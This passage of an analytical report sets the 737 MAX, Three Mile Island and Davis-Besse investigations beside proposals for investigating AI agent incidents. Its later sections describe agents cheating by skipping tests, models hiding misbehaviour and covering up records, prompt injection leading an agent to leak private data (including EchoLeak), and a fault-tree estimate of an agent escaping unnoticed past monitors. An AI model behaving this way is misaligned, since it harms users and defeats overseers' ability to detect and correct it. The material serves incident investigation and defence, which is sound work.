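The committee obtained many records that an investigator reconstructing a flight would have little reason to request, including a sales contract, a staff survey and details of employees' rewards. It learned that Boeing had given Teal stock options for keeping to the schedule, and had given its technical pilots an award for developing training that did not require simulators. These records help explain why the engineers' questions had no effect.

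Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the MAX factory, testified that in 2018 he told the 737's general manager that the military would halt production over safety problems like those he was seeing. The manager allegedly replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. This testimony supports the committee's finding that Boeing put production ahead of safety, but it is less relevant to the crashes themselves, because Pierson described problems in the factory and the fault in MCAS was in its design.

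The committee concluded that no single failure had caused the crashes. It blamed:

- pressure to cut costs and keep to the schedule;
- faulty assumptions about MCAS and about pilots;
- Boeing's concealment of important information;
- conflicts of interest among the employees who represented the FAA; and
- Boeing's influence over the FAA's managers.

It also strongly criticized the FAA's conduct between the crashes. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

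An internal FAA review, which the agency never finalised, found no breach of its regulations in the certification of MCAS. The committee took the two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the regulations were inadequate. The review's finding would not have settled a negligence claim, because American courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defence.

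The report has weaknesses as evidence. Only the committee's Democratic staff wrote it, it reads at times like a prosecutor's closing speech, and Boeing had no opportunity to cross-examine witnesses. The committee also struggled to get government records. The Department of Transportation let staff read the FAA's draft review but refused to hand over a copy, and after 17 months the committee still did not know how much of its original request was outstanding. However, the committee published many of the emails and interview transcripts behind its findings, so readers can check those findings. The law that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits does not cover such documents.

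### The certification law of December 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act three months after the committee reported. Several provisions correspond closely to what had gone wrong:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail.
- The FAA must require manufacturers that significantly change an existing design to assess combinations of failures, using realistic pilot response times.
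- The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them can face civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must adopt formal safety management systems, and their employees have legal protection when they report safety violations.

The first provision would have covered MCAS, and the second addresses the four-second assumption. Congress was less firm about cockpit alerts. The FAA had allowed the MAX to go without a modern system for ranking and displaying them. The law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without one after a two-year deadline, but in December 2022 Congress exempted the MAX versions still awaiting approval in exchange for other safety improvements.

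The law has not resolved doubts about Boeing's safety culture. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX. Workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The law deals mainly with approving designs, so it was poorly suited to preventing this manufacturing failure. The following month, an expert panel that the law had created reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture.

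### Four legal questions about the same facts

The investigators largely agreed on what MCAS had done, but that did not settle who was legally at fault, because each kind of case required different proof.

| Case | Who faced liability | What the other side had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Federal fraud case | Boeing | The company conspired to deceive the FAA |
| Trial of a former employee | Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot | He schemed to defraud the airlines that bought the aircraft |
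| Shareholders' suit | Boeing's directors | They failed in bad faith to oversee safety |
| Families' suits for damages | Boeing | Carelessness or a defective product caused the deaths |

The legal question also affects how people describe the cause. Indonesia's investigators looked at the whole chain of events. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), an appeal ruling in the fraud case, attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. That explanation fits a case about what Boeing told the officials who set the training requirements, but it leaves out MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

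### The prosecution of Boeing

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to compensate airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Prosecutors based the penalty on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. The agreement stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct, which fits poorly with the committee's evidence that avoiding simulator training was a goal of the whole programme.

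Forkner was the only person prosecutors took to trial. He had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual, and had boasted to a colleague about the money he saved Boeing by talking airlines out of simulator training. He mainly argued that he was a scapegoat for the company's wider failures. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of wire fraud. The verdict means that prosecutors had not proved his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and does not establish that he was a scapegoat.

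Families of the dead objected that the Justice Department had negotiated with Boeing without consulting them. The department had assumed that the families were not crime victims, because the charge was conspiracy to deceive a regulator. Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in October 2022 that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed them, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. He was deciding only whether the families had victims' rights, but his ruling came close to a finding that Boeing's deceit had caused the deaths.

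In May 2024 the department determined that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of independent monitor. In May 2025 prosecutors replaced the plea deal with a non-prosecution agreement and asked him to dismiss the charge. Hoodline's *Boeing Crash Families Shot Down as Appeals Court Slams Door on Case* (2026) reports that Boeing had to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including about $444.5 million for a victims' fund. The rest was a further $243.6 million penalty and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality programmes.

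Families who opposed the agreement argued that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction. They also objected that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead of answering to an independent monitor. The government replied that the agreement secured meaningful accountability and immediate public benefits, and that Boeing had improved its compliance programme. A trial, it argued, might end in acquittal, as Forkner's had. Other families wanted the case to end. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 supported the agreement and dozens more did not oppose it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

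O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 but sided with the objectors on several points. He called the government's fear of losing "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession covering every element of the charge, and he found that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed for public safety. But he concluded that a judge could not refuse a dismissal merely for disagreeing with prosecutors who acted in good faith (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal, and in May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

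The objectors were right that a negotiated confession is a poor substitute for a verdict. Boeing and the prosecutors agreed on its wording, and no witness had to defend the passage clearing senior management. But a guilty plea would not have produced a trial either, and a jury in this case would have considered whether Boeing deceived the FAA, not whether it designed MCAS carelessly. Their objection about the monitor matters more in practice, because the government had previously insisted that Boeing could not correct its own conduct without one.

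### The directors' duty to monitor safety

Boeing's shareholders brought a derivative suit, meaning a suit on the company's behalf, in the Delaware Court of Chancery. They relied on the Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 case. Under it, directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Ordinary negligence is not enough, and the judge, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, described this as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" for a claimant, as Mondaq (2021) reports.

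Zurn nevertheless allowed the case against the directors to proceed in September 2021, but dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. The shareholders alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash and ignored red flags after it, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). They said that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not discuss it regularly. Zurn ruled only that the allegations were strong enough for the case to continue, not that they were true.

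Boeing's records were crucial. As Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) explains, Zurn inferred that if the company had produced no document helpful to the directors on a point, none existed. A board therefore needs to discuss safety and keep records of those discussions.

The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on its behalf. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

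OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware corporations, so their directors have a duty to monitor central risks. The Boeing ruling suggests that those directors should arrange regular reports on safety tests and incidents instead of waiting for executives to bring them problems. But suits alleging that directors failed in this duty remain hard to win. In 2026 the Delaware court dismissed one over the safety and manufacturing problems that preceded the Alaska Airlines blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

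### The families' claims for damages

The families' lawsuits offered the most direct route to a ruling on negligence. But in 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight, and the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. The families therefore did not have to prove fault, and Boeing avoided a trial over its engineering decisions. Juries in these cases have only had to decide how much Boeing owes. In 2026 an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

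Airlines can still use the courts to find out what Boeing's leaders knew. Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air allege that Boeing persuaded them to buy the MAX by overstating its safety. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports that they have asked a federal judge to order a former Boeing executive to testify about the information that reached top leaders during the aircraft's development.

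## Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse: reporting and enforcement in nuclear power

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is connected to two of the best-known failures in American nuclear power. In 1977, its operators made a mistake during a near miss. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who had never heard about the near miss, made the same mistake, and a reactor partly melted. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid. Federal prosecutors brought charges over what the plant's staff had told the regulator, as they later did over what Boeing's staff had told theirs.

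### How the reactor at Three Mile Island melted

The reactor heated water in a sealed, pressurised loop. This water passed its heat to a second loop, which made steam to drive a turbine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, sets out the sequence of events in the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*:

1. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps in the second loop stopped. The turbine and reactor shut down automatically, but the fuel kept giving off heat.
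2. Pressure in the sealed loop rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it.
3. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. The control panel indicated that it was shut, because the light showed only whether the control system had sent a signal to the valve.
4. Cooling water escaped through the valve as steam. No instrument measured the water level above the fuel, so the operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the loop. That level was high, and they assumed that water covered the fuel.
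5. Emergency pumps were adding water. The operators feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, which would make the pressure hard to control, so they cut the flow.
6. The main cooling pumps began to vibrate as the pressure dropped, and the operators turned them off. The water level sank below the top of the fuel, which overheated.

More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. Little radioactivity escaped. The roughly two million people living nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and the NRC reports no detectable health effects.

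President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Congress gave it subpoena power, and it took more than 150 depositions in six months. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human mistakes. But it traced those mistakes to conditions the operators had not created. Their training had not prepared them for this kind of slow leak, their written procedures were confusing, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

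The commission held the plant's managers responsible for much of this and was equally critical of the NRC. The agency had concentrated on large, sudden pipe breaks and paid little attention to operators' training. The commission said the agency had also come to treat compliance with its rules as equivalent to safety. The House committee later made a similar criticism of the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX.

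### The warning from 1977

On 24 September 1977, the same kind of relief valve as at Three Mile Island stuck open at Davis-Besse. The engineering company Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. The operators at Davis-Besse also saw the pressurizer filling and cut the emergency cooling, but their reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power. After about 20 minutes they realised what was wrong and closed the backup valve. The fuel was undamaged.

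In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the operators' mistake at Davis-Besse could uncover the fuel if it were repeated at full power, and asked the company to send its customers new instructions. Another department raised a technical question about the proposal, nobody answered it, and the instructions had not gone out when the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months later. The NRC had also looked into the event at Davis-Besse without alerting other plants to the mistake. According to the NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, newspapers reported in the summer of 1979 that information in the company's analyses might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident or greatly reduced its consequences.

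The two events make about as strong a case for sharing near misses as there is, because they involved the same plant design, fault and human response. A bulletin might still not have prevented the accident, since the operators would have had to remember it during an emergency. The 1977 event is also a real-life version of Reason's substitution test. A different crew with similar training had made the same error, which suggests that the operators at Three Mile Island were not unusually careless.

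### Inspection by other companies

The power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. About every two years, it sends each plant a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants. The team watches the work, interviews employees and rates the plant. INPO also collects reports of faults and near misses and circulates the lessons, which nobody had done in 1978.

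INPO cannot fine or close a plant, but the chief executives of the power companies learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that companies accepted this because they expected another serious accident anywhere to turn the public against every nuclear plant. Each company therefore had a reason to worry about the worst operator.

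INPO's reviews are confidential so that staff will speak openly. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a public interest group, reasoning that INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. People living near a plant therefore cannot read its reviews or judge how strict they are.

### What plants have to report

The NRC publishes the reports that its own rules require. These rules, which it rewrote in 1983, are sections 50.72 and 50.73 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A revision in 2000 set these main deadlines.

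| Deadline | Examples of what the plant must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | It has declared an emergency. |
| 4 hours | It has begun a shutdown that its licence requires. |
| 8 hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded, or a fault could have stopped a safety system from doing its job. |
| 60 days | It must submit a written account of the event and its causes. |

The plant phones its early notifications to an NRC centre staffed around the clock, so the agency can respond before anyone understands the cause. The written report must describe how each component failed, the cause of each failure or human error, if known, and how staff discovered the problem. It must also assess how dangerous the event was, list earlier similar events at the plant and explain what the plant will do to prevent another.

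The eight-hour rule and the rule on written reports both include the phrase "could have", so they cover many near misses. A plant has to report a broken safety system even if nothing happened that day that required the system. But the rules only work if staff recognise that a problem is reportable, and staff at Davis-Besse had a harmless explanation for what they saw.

### Acid on the reactor lid

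The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the nuclear reaction. The acid also corrodes ordinary steel. The lid at Davis-Besse was a steel dome 6.5 inches (17 centimetres) thick, with a thin lining of stainless steel underneath. Control rods passed through the lid inside 69 tubes called nozzles. If a nozzle cracked, water could leak onto the top of the lid, turn to steam and leave the acid behind.

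Staff could inspect the lid only when the plant shut down to refuel, every two years, by pushing a camera through 18 small holes around its base. A federal appeals court's 2010 opinion, attached to a filing by the NRC (2010), describes what they found:

- **1996.** Radiation limited the inspection to an hour. The engineer Prasoon Goyal estimated that he had seen 50 or 60 per cent of the lid, and suggested adding access doors. The plant never did.
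- **1998.** An uneven layer of acid with some large lumps covered most of the lid. Rust-coloured deposits were coming out of the holes.
- **2000.** Deposits blocked the camera at five of the holes. Workers sprayed hot water and broke off lumps with metal bars, but left thick deposits near the top. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of the cleaning, had placed a hold on the lid that required action before the reactor restarted. David Geisen, an engineering manager, lifted it, stating that staff would remove all the acid first. They did not.

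In all three years, staff attributed the acid to leaking joints above the lid. The explanation was plausible because those joints had leaked before, but it gave staff a reason to tolerate deposits that covered the places where a leaking nozzle would show.

By 2001 that explanation was no longer reliable. Engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, another Babcock & Wilcox design, had found cracks running around the nozzles. Such a crack can break a nozzle off, and the pressure would then shoot it out of the lid and let cooling water escape. Goyal emailed Geisen and others that cleaning the lid should be a top priority, and pointed out that five of Davis-Besse's nozzles had been made the same way as the cracked ones. But in June Goyal also prepared a memorandum, which Geisen approved, concluding that the inspection could wait. In it, Goyal estimated that Davis-Besse would need about two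 and a half more years of operation to reach the same condition as Oconee.

### From delayed inspection to false statements

In August 2001 the NRC issued a bulletin asking high-risk plants to inspect all their nozzles by the end of the year or justify waiting. Davis-Besse did not plan to refuel until the spring. Its staff estimated that a January shutdown would last 45 days instead of 34, and the company would have spent more on replacement electricity.

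The FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran the plant, sent the NRC a series of letters arguing that it could safely wait. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006), the company admitted that the letters contained false statements. Employees wrote that they had inspected the whole lid in 1996, but their own videotape showed that they could not have. They also wrote that they had cleaned the lid in 2000, although several people who approved the letter knew that large deposits remained.

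The company then sent the NRC an estimate, based partly on one of the false statements, that the risk of damage to the reactor was acceptably low. The estimate assumed that the 1996 inspection had been complete. The engineer who had carried out that inspection assured the person making the estimate that this assumption was correct.

In drafting the first letter, Siemaszko wrote that the staff had inspected 95 per cent of the nozzles in 2000. When Goyal questioned this, Siemaszko changed it to "majority". When a contractor, Rodney Cook, asked what that meant, Siemaszko said 90 per cent, though none of the three had gone back to the lid to count.

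The NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002, about halfway between the two sides' dates. Its inspector general later found that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. The agency's chairman rejected that finding.

During the inspection that followed, workers found five cracked nozzles and, in March, a cavity about the size of an American football. Acid had eaten through the ordinary steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining to hold back water at more than 130 times atmospheric pressure.

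The NRC investigated the damage and the letters separately. Its technical inspectors documented ten apparent violations connected with the lid. On 22 April 2002 its Office of Investigations began an inquiry into whether the company and its employees had given the agency incomplete or inaccurate information. The office finished in August 2003 and sent its report to federal prosecutors, according to the NRC. Much of the evidence came from the plant's own tapes and condition reports, which contradicted the letters.

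These records make it fairly easy to distinguish technical failure from misconduct. The cracking was a technical failure, and blaming the joints for the acid in 1996 could have been an honest error. Running the plant for years without cleaning the lid properly was much harder to excuse. Marx might call it at-risk behaviour, and a court could well have found it negligent if anyone had been hurt. The criminal case began with the letters in which employees told the regulator they had done things they knew they had not done.

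The prosecutors therefore did not have to show that anyone had been careless with the reactor. NRC rules require information from plants to be "complete and accurate in all material respects", and a knowingly false statement to a federal agency is a crime even if it harms nobody. In a similar case in 1984, the operator of Three Mile Island pleaded guilty to a charge over improper leak tests carried out before the accident. Charges of this kind are easier to prove than negligence, but they can draw attention away from the more dangerous decisions, such as restarting a reactor with acid on its lid.

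### Who paid for Davis-Besse

In April 2005 the NRC fined the company $5.45 million, the largest fine in the agency's history (NRC 2006). In January 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million, and prosecutors deferred its prosecution until the end of that year. About $23.65 million of the $28 million went to the Treasury and the rest to community projects, including a wildlife refuge and housing. The company could not deduct the penalty from its taxes, and the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reported that it could not recover either fine from its customers. It also had to cooperate with prosecutors and, if they brought cases against individuals, give them copies of its lawyers' summaries of witness interviews.

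Critics thought this was too little. Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio congressman, called the penalty "a slap on the wrist" and wanted the company's leaders held accountable, according to The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine*. The $28 million was less than two weeks of income for the parent company, FirstEnergy, which had an annual income of $878 million. A senior official explained in the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) that the penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC. But if a company loses only what it gained when caught, and might never be caught, deceiving the regulator could still look worthwhile.

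The damage cost FirstEnergy far more than the penalty did. The plant stayed closed until 2004, and the company spent $600 million on repairs and replacement power, according to Claims Journal (2008). The prospect of such a loss should have deterred any operator who expected to find a hole in the lid, but it would have done less to deter people who had persuaded themselves that nothing was wrong.

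Prosecutors charged no senior executives. The cases against individuals ended as follows.

| Person | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| David Geisen | Engineering manager | A jury convicted him on three counts in 2007. He received four months' home confinement and three years' probation. |
| Andrew Siemaszko | Systems engineer | A jury convicted him in 2008. He received three years' probation and a $4,500 fine. |
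| Rodney Cook | Contractor who coordinated the letters | The jury acquitted him. |
| Prasoon Goyal and three other employees | Goyal was a design engineer | They signed deferred prosecution agreements. |

Siemaszko's conviction was the most disputed. He presented himself as a whistleblower whose managers had rejected his requests. His lawyer, Billie Pirner Garde, warned that nuclear workers would be less likely to raise safety concerns, while FirstEnergy said that he should have caught the damage and deserved to be fired. The Department of Justice (2008) cited testimony from a Labor Department investigator that Siemaszko had admitted lying to the NRC and that the Labor Department had dismissed his complaint. A just culture would not protect someone who knowingly misled a regulator. But Garde's concern is reasonable, because other workers could see that the engineer who had tried to delay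 the restart had a criminal record and that no executive did.

Geisen's case shows how hard it can be to prove what an engineer knew. The trial judge told jurors they could treat Geisen as having known the truth if he had purposely avoided it, a doctrine called deliberate ignorance. The appeals court upheld the instruction and the conviction. But in August 2009 the NRC's licensing board had already set aside the agency's order banning Geisen from nuclear work, because most of its members were not persuaded that he had known the statements were false.

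### Liability and insurance

A separate law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, governs compensation for nuclear accidents. It requires the operator of each large reactor to buy as much private insurance as the market offers, which has been $500 million per site since 2024. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors must contribute to a shared fund, bringing the total to more than $16 billion. The Act caps liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to handle further losses. The insurance covers whoever is legally responsible, including suppliers, so victims don't have to work out which company can pay. State law governs most claims, but if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators give up their main defences and claimants need not prove negligence. The NRC did not declare one for Three Mile Island. Even after a declaration, claimants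 must prove causation, which is often difficult with radiation. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a federal appeals court in 2003 dismissed the cases of 2,000 people who had sued over the accident, because they had no evidence of a dose large enough to affect their health.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Ortega bases a proposed AI incident regime partly on the NRC's system. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat to national security. The developer would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument. This definition of an incident is useful because it doesn't depend on harm. Under a similar definition, the cracks at Oconee would have counted as an incident for Davis-Besse, because they weakened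 the reasons for believing that Davis-Besse's own nozzles were sound. But Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can already use, so it would miss an agent that escaped during testing before release.

Reporting an incident first and explaining its causes later would also suit AI, since METR expects a full investigation of an agent's behaviour to take weeks or months. Nuclear plants must give first notice within hours, while California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents.

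Other parts of the nuclear system would be harder to copy. American reactors follow a small number of designs and run for decades, so a stuck valve at one plant is a direct warning to other plants of the same design. Frontier developers replace their models every few months and keep many details of their training secret. A report from one company may still help another, especially if it concerns a weakness in a tool or test environment that both use, but the second company will find it harder to tell whether its own models share the problem.

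Engineers also understand corrosion and cracking well enough to predict roughly how they will progress. Even so, the estimate of two and a half years at Davis-Besse was falsely reassuring, because it covered only cracks in the nozzles while acid was destroying the steel around them. AI developers have no comparable theory of how misbehaviour develops. Ortega noted in 2025 that researchers could not reliably extract the reasons for a model's output from the model, so developers subject to the nuclear requirement to state the cause "if known" would often have to leave it blank or guess.

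INPO depends on trust between companies that AI developers may lack. Most power companies served their own regions and did not compete for customers, so they lost little by letting another company's engineers into the control room. AI developers compete directly, and visitors could learn trade secrets. The shared insurance fund also gives nuclear operators a financial stake in each other's safety, but AI developers have no such arrangement.

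The NRC's strongest power comes from licensing. Davis-Besse had to answer the bulletin because it could not operate without the agency's permission, whereas no American agency licenses the training of AI models. The NRC also keeps at least two inspectors at each plant, and an AI regulator could try something similar. But inspectors worked at Davis-Besse throughout the years when acid was building up on the lid, and the agency still accepted the company's description of its inspections. The 1996 videotape would have shown that the description was false. Inspectors at an AI developer would need the same kind of original evidence, including the agents' transcripts, and enough time and expertise to check the company's summaries against it.

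## Methods for tracing an AI agent's failure to its causes

An investigator who has every transcript of an agent's run still has to work out why the agent acted as it did. In ordinary root-cause analysis, investigators start from the event and ask why at each step until they reach the root cause. In Tempe, this led investigators to features that Uber's engineers had built on purpose, such as the one-second delay before braking. Investigators could work out the delay's effect, and Uber could remove it. The causes of an AI agent's behaviour are seldom so easy to find.

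### Why ordinary root-cause analysis strains on agents

A model's behaviour comes mostly from training, in which an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. If an agent cheats, investigators won't find a rule telling it to, because nobody wrote one, and even the developer may have to guess at the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes to its training had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone. An investigator who checked those changes one at a time might have found no fault with any of them.

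A rerun may also differ from the original run, because models usually choose their words partly at random and an agent's actions depend on websites and other services that may have changed since the incident. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, recommends keeping at least the transcript and snapshots of the agent's files. Investigators could then use another language model to imitate the missing services, although a poor imitation might change the agent's behaviour.

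The written reasoning in a transcript, called a chain of thought, can be very revealing. In one OpenAI evaluation, an agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But a chain of thought may omit or misstate what caused the action. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that the reasoning of models trained to reason at length is generally more faithful than that of other models, but not entirely faithful. One warning sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake, the model probably did not rely on that reasoning.

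Developers can make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. Agents may also interfere with the records. In October 2026 METR warned of AI systems covering up their misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their recording tools as critical security infrastructure. Investigators should therefore check a chain of thought against the agent's actions and experiments.

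### The framework of Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan

Ezell and colleagues adapted methods that other industries use to study human error. They sort the causes of an agent's failure into three classes.

| Class | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the software around the model | Users reward agreeable answers over correct ones; a security scanner misses malicious text |
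| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | Instructions conflict; the agent has more access than it needs; a web page contains false information |
| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The agent overlooks a file, misreads a request, chooses a risky method or carries out a step incorrectly |

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page sends its user's private data to the attacker. The developer's failure to filter the text is a system factor, and the malicious page is a contextual factor. The agent makes a cognitive error if it treats the hidden text as a request from its user. Separating these causes helps identify who can act on each one: the developer can improve the filter, and the organisation using the agent can block the page.

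Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to describe a flaw in behaviour, without assuming that agents think like people. They regard these errors as the last link in a chain that begins with system and contextual factors. An inquiry that stopped at "the agent misunderstood" would therefore be as incomplete as one that stopped at Vasquez's phone use in Tempe. The classes can also overlap. For example, a training reward is part of the system but also defines the task. In such cases, they advise choosing whichever label helps to find a remedy.

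Each class of cause requires different evidence. To test for system factors, investigators need the system prompt, logs from the surrounding software, technical documentation and a history of changes. For contextual factors, they need the user's requests, the outside material the agent read and details of its tools. Cognitive errors, the class closest to the harm, leave fewer traces, so investigators have to infer them from the chain of thought, the agent's responses and actions, and data such as timestamps, or rerun the model. Identifying these errors depends heavily on the chain of thought, which may not accurately reflect the model's reasoning.

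Ezell and colleagues recommend putting some of this information in every incident report. Developers, and companies that deploy agents, would keep the more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it.

| Type of information | Include in the report | Keep and share on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs for the model and the software around it, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
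| System documentation and access | Links to public documentation, the exact model and system version, and settings needed to repeat the run | Training methods and data, test results, safeguards and change logs; for severe incidents, secure access to the model and its software |
| Tools | Each tool's identity, version, abilities, instructions and access requirements, and the user data it collects | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

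A developer can share logs only if it still has them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. An investigation that began two months after an undetected failure might find no logs. Ezell and colleagues suggest extending storage when an investigation needs it, and keeping logs longer from the start when agents do riskier work, such as handling money. Some approved customers have agreements under which the developer stores no data by default. A full investigation may then be impossible, so Ezell and colleagues propose restricting who qualifies.

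They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information showed that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Microsoft's fix had addressed the cause.

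Ezell and colleagues' framework has no class for a manager who shortens a schedule or understaffs a monitoring team, although the aviation classification they cite as a precedent has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation. This makes the framework better suited to explaining an agent's behaviour than to judging whether the company's decisions were negligent.

### Fault trees

Fault-tree analysis starts with an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s for an American missile system. An analyst joins failures with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if they must all occur. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that would together cause the event, but would not if any one of them were removed. On the 737 MAX, one false sensor reading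 could make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight, so a tree for that event would have a minimal cut set of one failure.

For an agent to reach an outside server unnoticed, an outside connection must be open, the agent must use it and the monitors must miss it. If the failures are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities. Suppose that the connection is open in 1 test in 50, that an agent with an open connection uses it 1 time in 10, and that the monitors miss this 1 time in 5. The chance is then

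1/50 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/2,500.

This is reassuring only if each test has its own settings. If 100 agents share the same faulty network, the connection is open to all of them. Each then has a 1 in 50 chance of escaping unnoticed, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (49/50)¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. This calculation is rough because agents running on the same model may behave alike, and because an agent searching for a way out does not fail at a known rate, as a wearing valve does.

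Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Simon Mylius, who used language models to suggest candidate causes from AI incident reports and arranged them in fault trees. This could help an analyst sort through many cases, but the analyst would still need the logs to confirm the suggestions.

### METR's questions about a model's tendencies

On 28 July 2026 METR published a proposal for investigating what an AI model is inclined to do, after an incident in which it acts against human intentions. METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder, its questions about the scope and character of the behaviour are:

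- Which models were involved, and under what conditions?
- Which safeguards were active?
- How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident?
- Did the agent take active steps to deceive people?
- Did separate copies of the model collude?
- Would the agent have done something more severe in other circumstances?

METR also asks about the behaviour's origin and the proposed remedy:

- Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour?
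- Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned changes reliably address the root causes?

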